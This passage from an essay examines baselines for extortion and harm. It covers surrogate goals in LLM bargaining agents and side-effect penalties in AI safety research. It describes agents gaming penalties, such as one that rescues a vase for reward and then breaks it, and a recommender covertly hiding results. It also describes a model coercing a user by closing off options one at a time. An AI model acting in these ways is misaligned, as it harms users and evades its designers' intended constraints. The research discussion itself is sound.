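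Armstrong concluded that settling on some default matters more than finding exactly the right one, since people can adjust once they know what it is. This is reassuring only if P can't change the default after people have adjusted. It also leaves open when to measure the default. If we measure it just before the second highwayman asks for money, he would not count as extorting the traveller.

### Being known to refuse

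A reader who replied to Armstrong proposed asking about Q's reputation instead of using a default. Q benefits from being known never to respond to proposals like P's if they are extortion, but from being known to respond if they are trade. Robbers have no reason to stop a traveller who is known never to pay them, whereas travel agents make no offers to a customer who is known never to buy holidays.

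Armstrong answered that this was just another way of defining a default. The reader partly agreed, but said that the comparison should vary what Q does, or what others believe she will do, rather than whether P decides to make a proposal. The difference matters when P's decision to do harm depends on what he expects to gain from Q.

In the table, the dictator takes ten rights from Q, which lowers her from 100 to 40, and then returns them in exchange for tasks that leave her at 60. "Known to respond" means Q pays the highwayman or does the dictator's tasks.

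| Case | Q known to refuse | Q known to respond | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second highwayman, who wants only money | 100 | 90 | Extortion |
| Second highwayman, who meant to kill her anyway | 0 | 90 | Trade |
| Dictator who took the rights in order to sell them | 100 | 60 | Extortion |
| Dictator who took them because he feared a revolt | 40 | 60 | Trade |

For the dictator, this test gives the same results as a baseline set just before P began his plan. By this test, however, the robber who really meant to kill is trading. The reader accepted something like this, saying that if someone was going to hit him anyway, he would like the option of paying to be hit less hard. The test's advantage is that it depends on P's behaviour, for which there may be evidence. For example, a robber who never stops travellers with empty purses is probably not killing for its own sake.

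The test must also specify when Q became known for refusing. If she acquires that reputation only after the dictator has taken her rights, she does better by responding, so his proposal looks like trade. The test therefore requires that she was known to refuse before he acted.

It also matters whether the test is applied to one person or to everyone in her position. A dictator who takes rights from a million people will take Q's too, even if she alone is known to be stubborn. If she refused his proposal, she would have no way to recover them, so for her it is trade. For the million together it is extortion, because he would gain nothing by taking their rights if all of them were known to refuse. The man who bought up the penicillin had never heard of Q, so his proposal is also trade for her alone but extortion for everyone in her position together. An agent that protects only its own user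 would therefore accept terms that all users together have reason to refuse.

P could also try to pass the test by becoming someone who enjoys doing harm, so that he would do it whether or not Q responds. But if he changed because he expected her to respond, he would have had no reason to change if she had already been known for refusing. The test therefore still detects extortion if Q's reputation is established before he changes.

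Another reader suggested defining extortion by what P spends to improve his bargaining position to Q's detriment. That definition would cover the penicillin buyer, who pays for stock he doesn't need, and the employer who pays for guards. It misses people who gain their advantage without spending anything, such as Lyons's debtor, who worsened Q's position by failing to pay her.

### Surrogate goals

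Even an agent with a sound policy will sometimes refuse to give in to a threat that P then carries out. A surrogate goal is meant to make that outcome harmless. Suppose an AI agent makes decisions for Bob, and his rival Alice tells it that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has instructed the agent to mind Alice burning $100 of her own money as much as the advertisements. She can now threaten to burn the money instead, and the agent will be equally likely to give in.

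Suppose the advertisements would cost Bob $500 and his agent refuses three times in ten. Without the surrogate goal, he loses an average of 0.3 × $500 = $150 to threats that Alice carries out. With it, she burns $100 when his agent refuses, which costs Bob nothing. Her costs and her chance of success stay the same. Bob still leaves the market seven times in ten, because a surrogate goal removes only the damage from threats, whereas bargaining solutions that resist threats reduce what Alice can gain by making them.

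Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether agents built on language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the other version, it threatens to burn its own money. They wanted the model to give in to threats to burn money exactly as often as it had given in to ordinary threats before it had a surrogate goal.

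The researchers compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. The second was fine-tuning, or further training, on examples of responses to both kinds of threat. In the third, the model detected a threat to burn money, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responded to the translation, with each step in a separate conversation. Because the model didn't see the original threat in the last step, it couldn't reason that burning money wouldn't harm its user. The fourth method was the same, except that the researchers had trained the model to translate.

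Fine-tuning came closest to the target, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers also checked for side effects with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats. A surrogate goal should not change an agent's behavior in these scenarios.

| Method | Match between responses to the two threats | Typical change in unrelated choices about burning money |
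|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Poor | A little over 5 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Poor | More than 10 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Oesterheld and colleagues preferred the three-step method overall because of its small side effects. It worked poorly with GPT-3.5, which refused so many translations that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. The other models tested included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. These are also old now, and a current model might follow the simple prompt much better.

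The three-step method works only if the model first recognises a threat. Its detection prompt asks whether the text contains a coercive threat, explained as one party intimidating another to gain something, and then whether the threat is to burn the threatener's own money. If either answer is no, the model responds as if it had no surrogate goal. Fine-tuning has no separate detection step, and adding one in a preliminary experiment did not improve the results. But people had already decided which situations were threats when they put together the training examples.

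Neither approach specifies a baseline. The prompt with instructions for responding to threats includes examples of effective threats. In one, a competitor demands a 15 per cent discount and says he will otherwise open a shop in the same city and undercut the owner. He is normally entitled to open a shop, so on a moral baseline he is making an offer rather than a threat. In the prompt, "threat" evidently means any announcement of unwelcome consequences, which is adequate when someone announces the consequences in advance in every scenario.

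The dictator's method would be harder to deflect. Suppose the fraudulent company has already spread the rumours and offers to retract them if the restaurant owner buys a listing. A detector that looks for intimidation might classify this as an offer of help. Even if it detected a threat, there is no obvious harmless equivalent, because a company that has already burned its money can't offer to restore it. The surrogate would have to be reversible, such as locking the money in an account and offering to release it.

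### Baselines for side effects

Other researchers have used baselines to stop agents from doing accidental damage. A robot that gets a reward only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to avoid a vase in its path. Its designer could list everything it must not break, but a more general solution is to penalise it for changing its surroundings. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the total reward at each step as

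task reward − *β* × deviation from the baseline

where *β* sets the weight of the penalty. They compared three baselines:

- The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began.
- The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in its latest step.

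This work concerns side effects on objects such as vases, not coercion, which involves making a demand of someone. But the three baselines raise the same question as baselines for threats, namely which point in time the baseline should come from. Krakovna and colleagues tested how simple learning agents responded to each baseline in small grid worlds.

In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it takes the world further from its starting state. Under two of the three penalties tested with the starting-state baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt before the person could eat it. It was trying to prevent a change it hadn't caused and nobody wanted it to prevent.

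The inaction baseline solves this problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi without the agent. It creates a different problem when the agent's task is to save something. In another world, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a belt, and the agent gets a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, got the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

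Gauthier's comparison with a world without P similarly lets P take back nearly everything he has given Q. The agent with the vase has an even stronger incentive to take the benefit back, because its penalty continues until it does.

The stepwise baseline avoids both kinds of behaviour. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it intact, so breaking it would be a new deviation. To catch delayed effects, the method compares two futures in which the agent does nothing from now on, one with its latest action and one without it. It therefore penalises an agent as soon as the agent puts a vase on the belt, even though the vase breaks several steps later.

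However, the agent is penalized for each loss only once and never has to compare Q's current position with her original one. Suppose Q starts at 100 and would stay there if left alone. Each day the agent does something that earns it a task reward of 3 and leaves her 2 worse off. The penalty equals her loss, with *β* set at 1.

| Day | Q's position | Penalty, stepwise baseline | Penalty, inaction from the start |
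|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 96 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 90 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 80 | 2 | 20 |
| Total for ten days | | 20 | 110 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent's reward exceeds its penalty by 1 every day, so it has no reason to stop. After ten days its rewards total 30 and its penalties 20, and Q is down to 80. With the inaction baseline, the penalties would total 110, so continuing would leave it with a net loss. Setting *β* above 1.5 would stop the agent even with the stepwise baseline, but it would also discourage useful actions with small costs. A rule that blocked only losses of more than 5 in a single step would never apply.

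The stepwise baseline works better in the dictator's case. If he took ten rights at once, Q would lose 60, and he would incur the penalty then, before proposing anything. The penalty deters him if he expects to gain less than 60 from selling the rights back, but it doesn't apply to the sales themselves.

Inaction can be a poor baseline when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so an agent judged against inaction incurs no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. They suggest using a better default, such as following the road, but say it is hard to define one that suits every task. A company could exploit this weakness by designing a service that closes automatically unless someone renews it each month. If an AI agent ran the service, letting it close would count as doing nothing.

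### Side-effect penalties since 2025

The early experiments needed a perfect model of a tiny world. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that such penalties are still limited to fairly simple settings. The penalties require a designer to observe the state of the world, and advanced agents work in open-ended environments that nobody can observe completely.

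The stepwise baseline has remained in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for an agent that considers how its actions affect others, because it doesn't penalise one action several times or penalise inaction. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation, which penalises actions that greatly change how well an agent could pursue a range of other goals. The newer method allows other ways of scoring deviations and adjusts the weight of the penalty as the agent works, with a formal guarantee on how often the agent will break the rules.

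*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) also tested a side-effect penalty on language-model agents that do one another favours, some of which could damage the work of an absent team. Penalising such damage reduced the rate of harm among these risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Automatic reports of the errors that earlier edits had caused seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant favours instead of refusing them.

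*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing agents' actions somewhat as an insurer would, using a baseline set by contract. An action has a side effect if it changes something the contract lists, such as a ledger or a database, compared with doing nothing or with another default the contract names. The change counts only if the agent can't freely reverse it within agreed limits of time and cost. This makes the baseline clear, but whoever writes the contract can leave out the things an agent is likely to damage.

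Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, define the baseline as how well things would go from the moment an agent becomes available if nobody deployed it. Anything below that is detrimental, but the harm may be as minor as a robot knocking over a vase. They therefore add a much lower reference point, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. How catastrophic an agent is depends on how far it moves the world from the first value towards the second. If the two values are 100 and 0, an agent that lowers the value to 95 has done some damage, and one that lowers it to 10 has undone most of what people had built.

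Because this baseline doesn't move while the agent is running, many small losses add up. But if a company replaces an agent every six months and measures each new version from its own deployment date, the damage done by one version becomes part of the baseline for the next.

### Defaults in definitions of harm

A penalty for harm also requires a definition of harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define it by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened if the agent had taken some default action:

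harm = the average of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom survive anyway. The second cures 80 per cent and kills the remaining 20 per cent. Both treatments have a survival rate of 80 per cent, so an agent that considers only survival rates is indifferent between them. If the default is no treatment, the first harms nobody, but the second harms 10 per cent of patients, because half of those it kills would have lived without it. An agent that gives extra weight to harm will choose the first, as doctors do.

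Richens and colleagues choose a default to suit the case. The default might be a placebo for a medicine, and standard clinical practice for a claim of negligence. In the dictator example, the choice of default determines whether Q is harmed. If the default is to make no deals after taking her rights, Q would have stayed at 40, so selling them back benefits her by 20 and does not harm her. If the default is to leave her rights alone, she would have had 100 but ends at 60, so she is harmed by 40.

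In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object that on this definition nobody can do harm by taking the default action. A doctor who follows the guidelines may prescribe a drug that causes a rare and terrible allergic reaction, and surely the drug has harmed the patient. They use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level when an alternative would have led to a better outcome.

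Their examples show how expectations can set the default. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin had no reason to expect any clubs, so he has missed a benefit but suffered no harm. If Batman is instead a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddie for years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season, the default is that Robin gets his clubs, and keeping them harms him. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

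Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing the default. They consider this flexibility an advantage because it shows what people disagree about. The flexibility also lets Batman influence the default. If he announces that he will give no more gifts, Robin may have no reason to expect clubs a year later, and a default based on expectations would then be lower.

In another of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and swerves into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. The manufacturer had assumed that drivers need ten seconds to react, and the crash was eight seconds away, so the car could only swerve or do nothing. Doing nothing would have injured Bob more seriously. Bob says that if the car had warned him, he could have steered clear of both obstacles. The car has a good justification for harming him if the comparison includes only the two actions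 the manufacturer allowed, but not if it also includes a warning and Bob is right about his driving. The manufacturer's limits on the car therefore affect how we judge what it did.

Later definitions have kept a comparison of this kind. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) builds on the causal account of Beckers and colleagues. It measures the harm of a decision, as represented in an AI system's internal model, against a baseline decision that had a harmless result. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares any two actions open to an agent. If one is better on average, the people it harms are those who would have done better with the other. This comparison doesn't require a default action, but it excludes any option the agent has already removed.

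### Control over a user's options

Some work on AI applies the word "coercion" to control over people's options. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) start from the philosopher Allen Wood's definition, on which P coerces Q by reducing Q's acceptable choices to one. Search engines and other recommender systems determine which options their users see. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that such a system could be said to exert coercive power over a user who relies on it if it hides results to serve its own objectives better.

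This definition uses no baseline, so P gains nothing by reducing Q's choices early. Hiding search results fits the definition less clearly. Unlike a traveller with a gun at her head, who knows what her options are, a user who never sees a cheaper flight doesn't know that she has lost an option. Carroll and colleagues say that people who are aware of an influence and don't agree to it are coerced, and that manipulation is probably always covert. By that standard, a recommender that secretly hides results is manipulating its users. It would be coercing them if they knew about the filtering and had no other way to search.

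To measure how much a recommender has changed its users, we would also have to know what they would be like without it. Carroll and colleagues point out that being without it could mean getting random recommendations, posts in date order, a competitor's system or no platform at all. The user's own starting point is a poor baseline too, because people change without being manipulated, and someone who reads the news ought to change some of her beliefs.

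London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, give a definition of coercion closer to the philosophical ones. They represent a person's freedom as the set of things she is able to do and be. P coerces Q if he uses force or threatens to replace her initial set with one she likes less, and he has no independent right to restrict her in this way. They take the idea of a threat from Nozick and the requirement about rights from Wertheimer.

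London and Heidari give the example of ransomware, a program that locks a person's files until she pays. The criminal does with files what the dictator does with rights. They call this coercion because they compare her position with the one she had before the program locked her files.

Their other example is closer to the free supplier case. As job advertisements move online, a few firms may control access to them and could then demand sensitive personal information from applicants who need the advertisements to find work. London and Heidari say that such firms could exert coercive force. By their definition, that depends on whether a firm has the right to exclude people who refuse its terms. A company that built its site without breaking any rules will say it has that right.

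A test of an AI agent can easily miss coercion that works by removing someone's options if the test uses only explicit threats as examples of coercion. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) examines which harms models will do for the sake of a goal. Its mildest example of coercion is a threat to reveal someone's embarrassing mistake unless she complies with a demand. A model that refused to make that threat might still close off a user's alternatives one at a time and then offer to help.
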